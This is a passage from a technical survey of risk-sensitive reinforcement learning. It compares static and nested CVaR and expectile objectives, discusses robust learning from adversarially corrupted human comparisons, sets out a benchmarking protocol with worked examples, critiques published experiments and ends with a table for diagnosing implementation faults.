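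### Why acting on the learned CVaR fails

A distributional agent can evaluate a fixed policy well and still choose poor actions. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, write that such agents are commonly made risk-averse by replacing the mean in the value function with a risk measure. With CVaR, the agent in each state takes the action whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022) showed that this rule optimises neither the static nor the nested objective.

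An extra decision before version B shows how this can happen. The agent may either enter version B or take a sure payment of −75. At level 0.7, the three approaches give:

| Approach | Action planned for $s_1$ | Value of entering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR with commitment | Safe | −71.4 | Enter |
| Nested CVaR | Gamble | −67.3 | Enter |
| Highest CVaR of the learned distribution | Gamble | −85.7 | Take −75 |

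The distributional agent chooses its later actions as the nested agent does but evaluates them as the static agent does, so it declines to enter. The other two agents would enter, so declining is not optimal for either the nested or the static objective.

Lim and Malik correct this by fixing a target at the start and tracking the rewards collected since then. In each state, the agent uses the learned distributions to choose the action with the smallest mean shortfall below what remains of the target. In the example, the agent then enters version B and plays safe. Luo and Delage explain that this method can recover the optimal behaviour from the return distributions of a Markov policy if that policy is itself CVaR-optimal. Otherwise, the agent must learn distributions for each combination of state and running total.

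### Policies that ignore the running total

Many of the policy-gradient methods search only among Markov policies, whose actions depend on the current state alone. These include the quantile-gradient method and the methods of Greenberg et al., Patel et al., and Kim and Min. More data cannot close the gap between the best Markov policy and the best policy overall.

In the earlier variation on version A, the agent first collects either 40 or nothing. A policy that plays safe only after collecting 40 has a CVaR of 4 at level 0.5, while the best Markov policy has a CVaR of 0. Randomising does not narrow this gap, because the CVaR of a mixture of two policies never exceeds the higher of their CVaRs.

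The static expectile has the same limitation, although the best behaviour can be the reverse. At level 0.2, the best policy gambles after collecting 40 and plays safe after collecting nothing, which gives an expectile of 11.0. The best Markov policy always gambles and gets 10.9. This loss is tiny but may be larger in other problems.

Kim and Min defend the restriction on practical grounds, since they expect a system's designer to know which factors matter for its decisions and to include them in the state. If the running total matters, the designer can add it to the policy's inputs, as Mead and colleagues do, and the gradient formulas stay the same. The policy then has one more continuous input to learn from, and the algorithm can still stop at a poor local optimum.

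### Rewards learned from human comparisons

All these methods assume that the agent observes its rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent has to infer them from people's judgements. Ni and Lai do this for static CVaR, using a person's comparisons of each run with a fixed reference. An adversary reverses some of these comparisons.

The method assumes that the reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A person compares runs with a reference run, and the probability that they prefer a run rises with its reward minus the reference run's reward. The comparisons therefore reveal rewards only relative to the reference run. This is enough for choosing a policy, because subtracting a constant from every return lowers every policy's CVaR by that constant.

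False answers can change both the ranking of policies and which runs seem to belong to the tail. Ni and Lai's algorithm therefore limits the influence of any single answer. It gives less weight to a comparison when the run has features that earlier comparisons covered poorly, since a false answer would distort the estimate most there. It fixes this weight before the answer arrives, so the adversary cannot change the weight by reversing that answer. The algorithm considers all reward weights that are plausible given the data and selects the combination of reward weights, target and policy with the highest CVaR. This optimism makes the agent explore behaviour that might be good. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting the comparisons consistently reduced the agent's total loss compared with the same method without this weighting.

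The policy depends on the running total, which the agent must compute from its estimated rewards because it never observes the true total. Errors in those estimates therefore also affect the agent's calculation of how far it is from its target.

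## Comparing methods and diagnosing failures

Two risk-averse agents can both work as intended and still behave differently if one maximises a static CVaR and the other a nested expectile. A fair comparison separates the effect of the objective from that of the algorithm. Recent experiments do this only in part, and several of their results have more than one explanation.

### A protocol for comparisons

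A comparison should begin by stating whether each method's objective is static or nested, along with its risk measure, risk level, discount factor and horizon. It should also state whether the level applies to costs or rewards. Patel and colleagues train on costs, so their expectile level of 0.9 is equivalent to 0.1 for rewards.

The next step is to run each program on a problem with a known answer. The lottery tests for sign errors because its CVaR at level 0.2 is −40, and no CVaR can exceed the mean. In version A of the two-state example at level 0.5, the best static CVaR is 0, and a program that returns 4 is using the faulty risk-level recursion. In version B at level 0.7, a correct static method returns −71.4 and a correct nested method returns −67.3.

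A comparison then needs to score every method on the same static measure as well as on its own objective. An example from Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* shows why one score is not enough. An agent can take a sure payment of, say, 0.1, or a gamble that pays 1 unless two successive events both happen. If each event has probability 0.5, the gamble's static CVaR at level 0.4 is 0.375, but its nested CVaR is 0. An agent that maximizes nested CVaR therefore takes the 0.1 and scores badly on static CVaR, even though its choice is optimal for its own objective.

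The nested score is harder to obtain because it cannot be estimated from complete runs alone. For this reason, Luo and Delage report static CVaR for their nested methods. In a small problem with known probabilities, one can compute the nested value of a trained policy by iterating its Bellman equation. In a larger problem, one can estimate it from many sampled next states, using a simulator that can restart from any state.

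An expectile and a CVaR at the same level imply different degrees of risk aversion, and the levels at which they match depend on the return distribution. The expectile at 0.1 equals the CVaR at 0.2 for the lottery, but the CVaR at about 0.46 for a normal distribution. A better approach is to train each method at several levels and plot the mean return of every resulting policy against its static CVaR at one fixed level. One method is better than another if it achieves a higher mean return at the same CVaR.

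Finally, the test needs enough runs to estimate CVaR precisely. Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the returns fall in the tail, so 100 tail returns at $\alpha = 0.05$ require 2,000 runs. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is then about 0.055 standard deviations of the return. With 100 runs, it is about 0.25 standard deviations, which is often larger than the difference between two methods.

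Checking whether training would succeed again takes several independent training runs with different random seeds, because more test runs of one trained policy only give information about that policy. The report should give the variation between seeds separately from the variation between test runs.

### A four-state chain with a known answer

Lim and Malik devised a test problem that is small enough to solve by hand but has continuous rewards. The agent moves through the states $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in order and stops at $x_3$. In each of the first three states it chooses between two actions, and the choice affects only the reward:

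- The bold action gives a normal reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.
- The cautious action gives a normal reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4.

The discount factor is 0.9. Patel and colleagues use the same chain but replace each reward with a cost of 1 minus that reward, so the two papers' results are directly comparable.

If the agent fixes its actions in advance, its return is a sum of independent normal rewards and is itself normal. For a normal return with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both risk measures have the form $\mu - k\sigma$. The number $k$ depends only on the measure and the level. For CVaR it is

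$$k = \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For the expectile, the balance equation gives the level that belongs to each $k$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\varphi(k) - k\,(1 - \Phi(k))}{2\varphi(k) + k\,(2\Phi(k) - 1)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

At $x_1$ the agent has two actions left. Two bold actions give a mean of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.81}$, or 1.345. Two cautious actions give a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.538. The plans are equally good when

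$$1.9 - 1.345\,k = 1.52 - 0.538\,k ,$$

which gives $k = 0.471$. This corresponds to an expectile level of 0.234 and a CVaR level of 0.72. Below these levels the agent should be cautious in both states. Mixing the two actions is worse at the switching point. Patel and colleagues locate the switch between 0.76 and 0.77 in their cost convention, which agrees with 0.234.

The same calculation for the other states gives:

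| Planning from | Actions left | k at the switch | Expectile level | CVaR level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 3 | 0.575 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0.471 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The switching level changes with the number of actions left because independent rewards partly cancel, as they do over repeated plays of the lottery. Lim and Malik report slightly different CVaR levels, about 0.625 at $x_0$ and 0.83 at $x_2$. A test should therefore use levels some distance from the switch.

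A nested agent deducts $k$ standard deviations at every step, so it compares single rewards and switches at $k = 1/3$ in all three states. The chain can therefore show which objective a program optimises. At a CVaR level of 0.75, the best plan from $x_0$ is bold throughout, with a static CVaR of 2.04. The nested agent is cautious throughout, which gives a static CVaR of 1.90 and a nested value of 1.71. An agent that picks the action with the highest CVaR under its learned return distributions is also cautious everywhere. Lim and Malik criticise this rule, and their own method, which tracks a target, beat it on this chain at every level they tested.

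The known answer covers only plans that ignore the rewards received along the way, and an agent that tracks its running total can do better. On the last step, the cautious action has the smaller mean shortfall if the agent needs less than about 1.47 to reach its target, and the bold action does if the agent needs more. A running-total method that scores slightly above the best fixed plan is therefore not necessarily faulty.

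Patel and colleagues ran their expectile policy gradient on the chain with five seeds, using 50,000 updates of 64 runs each. It found the best plan at every expectile level they tried, which is good evidence that the gradient formula and the code are correct. We can learn little about efficiency from 3.2 million runs of a three-step problem. They trained on discounted returns but plotted the expectile of undiscounted ones. The mismatch is harmless on this chain because removing the discount moves the switching level at $x_0$ only from 0.190 to 0.189.

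### Nested expectile against nested CVaR

Luo and Delage tested their actor–critic algorithms for nested objectives in four environments, with ten seeds each. They modified the environments so that an observer can recognise cautious behaviour:

- In a maze, the shortest path crosses a state whose reward has a mean of −1 but can be anything from −20 to 20. A longer path avoids it.
- In a cliff walk, falling costs 100 and ends the run. Sideways moves near the edge may slide the agent towards the cliff, so the safest path is the longest.
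- In a lunar lander simulation, every step in the right half of the screen adds noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.
- In a pendulum task, the agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole upright. To the right of a certain point, each reward also has noise with a standard deviation of about 10.

In the pendulum, such noise strongly affects a nested objective even at an expectile level of 0.4, which is close to risk-neutral. The noise lowers the value of each reward by about 1.6, so a step on the right is worth about −0.6 instead of 1, and the agent has a clear reason to stay on the left.

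Luo and Delage's two actor–critic algorithms and the PPO-based expectile method of Jiang and colleagues all learned the cautious path in the maze and the cliff walk. The two actor–critic algorithms learned faster, which Luo and Delage attribute to reusing old transitions. On the lander, their expectile algorithm stayed in the quiet half more often than a risk-neutral baseline and had a higher static CVaR at level 0.2. Their CVaR algorithm also tended to stay in the quiet half, but its scores were slightly below the baseline's. On the pendulum, both algorithms spent more time in the quiet region than the baseline. The PPO-based method failed to learn a reasonable policy on either the lander or the pendulum.

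The expectile method did best overall, but the two methods' objectives were not equally cautious. The table lists the levels used in the paper and how many standard deviations each would subtract from the mean of a normally distributed outcome.

| Environment | Expectile level | Deduction | CVaR level | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze and cliff walk | 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.1 | 1.75 |
| Lunar lander | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
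| Pendulum | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

On the lander, the expectile agent had the more cautious objective, which may explain part of its better tail score. That difference cannot explain why the CVaR algorithm scored below a risk-neutral one. Luo and Delage attribute this to tuning, since the CVaR algorithm has to balance three learning speeds. For each algorithm on the lander and the pendulum, they searched six learning rates for the policy, three ratios for the value function and three risk levels.

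The tail scores are also imprecise. Each is the average of the three worst returns from 15 runs. For normal returns, its standard error is about 0.4 standard deviations, or about 0.12 after averaging over ten seeds. The scores are also slightly optimistic, because the three worst of 15 normal returns are on average 1.31 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the true CVaR at 0.2 is 1.40 below. This bias affects all methods similarly, so a large gap between two curves is still informative, but a small one is not.

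These experiments show that an agent can learn recognisably cautious behaviour from single transitions, and that the expectile version is easier to tune. They do not show how well either method trades average reward for safety. On the lander and the pendulum the noise has a mean of zero, so an agent can avoid it with little or no loss of average reward. The experiments also do not settle how good the earlier CVaR method of Coache and colleagues is. It performed poorly in all four environments, but Luo and Delage had replaced its value updates with their own, so they tested only its policy gradient.

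With neural networks, both algorithms got worse when $\alpha$ was too small. Luo and Delage suggest that the agent then treats its uncertainty early in training as risk and explores less. The nested objective may also contribute, because it subtracts a penalty at every noisy step. On the lander, at an expectile level of 0.05, noise with a standard deviation of 3 lowers the value by more than 3 per step.

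### Static expectile against three baselines

Patel and colleagues compared their static expectile method with REINFORCE (the basic policy gradient for the mean return), a CVaR policy gradient and a mean–variance method. They used three tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo: an arm that reaches for a point, a one-legged hopping robot and a pole balanced on a cart. They trained each method with five seeds and ran each trained policy 250 times in testing. Each table cell gives the mean return, followed by the expectile of the returns at level 0.1.

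| Training objective | Reacher | Hopper | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (REINFORCE) | −28.5 / −31.7 | 340 / 243 | 997.9 / 981.3 |
| Mean–variance | −20.8 / −23.2 | 431 / 354 | 998.3 / 986.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −28.1 / −31.4 | 350 / 252 | 965.0 / 787.1 |
| Expectile, α = 0.1 | −20.5 / −23.0 | 1,055 / 672 | 999.6 / 996.1 |

The expectile method has the best expectile and the best mean in every task, though its lead over mean–variance in expectile on Reacher is tiny. REINFORCE aims to maximise the mean, so it must have stopped well short of its own optimum if a risk-averse method achieved a higher mean. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this for the hopper, where they write that REINFORCE found no reasonable policy. They suggest that the unequal weights on good and bad runs may have helped the expectile method to learn, but they have no theoretical justification for this.

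The results therefore show that the expectile gradient trained better under these settings, but they are weak evidence on whether the expectile is the better objective. A simple control would be to run the same program at $\alpha = 1/2$, where it maximises the mean and uses the average return as its baseline. Any remaining difference would come from the objective. The published tables do not include this control.

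The CVaR baseline also had less data to learn from. Each update on Reacher and Hopper used 16 runs, and the baseline learned only from the worst tenth, which is one or two runs, while the expectile method learned from all 16. Learning from every run is a real advantage when runs are hard to collect, but a CVaR method with larger batches might have done much better. All methods were also scored on the objective that the expectile method optimizes, and the tables don't include static CVaR for any method.

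On the hopper, the expectile policy's returns have a standard deviation of 656, against 130 for REINFORCE. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since well-known algorithms also vary a lot on it. The standard deviation covers test runs and does not separate the five seeds, so it does not show whether every policy was erratic or some seeds failed. A policy trained at the milder level of 0.35 had a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 264. If its returns were roughly normal, its expectile at 0.1 would be about 770, higher than the 672 of the policy trained for that objective. Scoring every policy at every level would reveal such cases.

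On the pendulum, the problem is that all methods trained with a discount factor of 0.99 but were scored on undiscounted returns. A pole that falls after 500 of 1,000 steps loses half of its undiscounted return but less than 1% of its discounted return. The scores therefore depend heavily on later steps that had almost no weight in the training objective.

### Static CVaR against an exact solution

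Muni and colleagues chose a problem small enough for value iteration so they could compare their Q-learning algorithm with a nearly exact answer. A robot crosses a four-by-five grid, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for a step in a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. The discount factor is 0.9. They trained with ten seeds and simulated 10,000 runs of each policy at levels from 0.01 to 1, which leaves 100 returns in the tail even at 0.01.

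As the level fell, the worst returns improved and the robot entered craters less often. At low levels, both algorithms had a better static CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. After 50,000 training episodes, Q-learning was close to the value-iteration solution. It deviated slightly and varied more between seeds at levels between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switched from the bottom corridor to a longer, safer path. Two policies have almost the same value near such a switch, so a small estimation error can change the route. A disagreement between the algorithms is less worrying there than at a level where one route is clearly best.

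A second experiment checked the rounding of the running total. The bounds from rounding up and rounding down stayed in the right order and moved closer together as the grid became finer. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With 5,000 grid points covering −110 to 110, it allows an error of about 4 at level 0.1 and about 40 at level 0.01, for returns between −100 and 0. At very low levels, the evidence that the policy is good comes from the simulated runs.

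This is the most careful of the three studies, but it has the narrowest question, which is whether the algorithms solve the problem they were designed for. The results confirm that they do. The only outside baseline is risk-neutral, so the results do not show how the algorithms compare with other CVaR methods.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

A policy may perform badly because the objective is wrong, the recursion is faulty or there is too little data. The quickest way to tell these causes apart is to freeze the policy, simulate it many times and compare its static score with the value the program computes. If the two differ, the fault is in the evaluation, and if they match but the policy is still poor, the fault is in the search for a better one.

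A reported value above the simulated one can come from the risk-level recursion, but also from nested CVaR, which can exceed static CVaR, as in version B. A nested expectile at a cautious level never exceeds the static expectile, so for that measure such an excess always indicates an error.

When every value drifts towards zero, you can identify the cause from the rate of decline. The standard running-total recursion has a false solution of zero, which Muni and colleagues identified. If the program uses this recursion, each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest entry of a bounded table by at most $\gamma$. Once the entries are close to zero, the table can appear to have converged.

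| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reported value is above the simulated one | The program optimises with the risk-level recursion, or it reports a nested CVaR | Run version A at level 0.5. A value of 4 instead of 0 indicates the faulty recursion |
| Plans reverse midway | The agent applies a static measure afresh in later states, which resets its target | Run version B at CVaR level 0.7. An agent that keeps its target at 0 plays safe in $s_1$, and one that resets it gambles |
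| The agent is too cautious on long horizons | The objective is nested and has a fixed level per step | Evaluate one and then ten plays of the lottery at CVaR level 0.1. Nested CVaR falls from −90 to −900, static CVaR only to −185 |
| The agent does not learn at small α | All returns in the tail are equal, or the batch has too few tail runs. In nested methods, caution may suppress exploration | Count the distinct returns in the tail of each batch, then train at a higher level and lower it gradually |
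| All values drift to zero | The running-total recursion has no reward before the end, and the table of values is bounded | See whether the largest value shrinks by a factor of γ on each pass, then switch to the redistributed reward |
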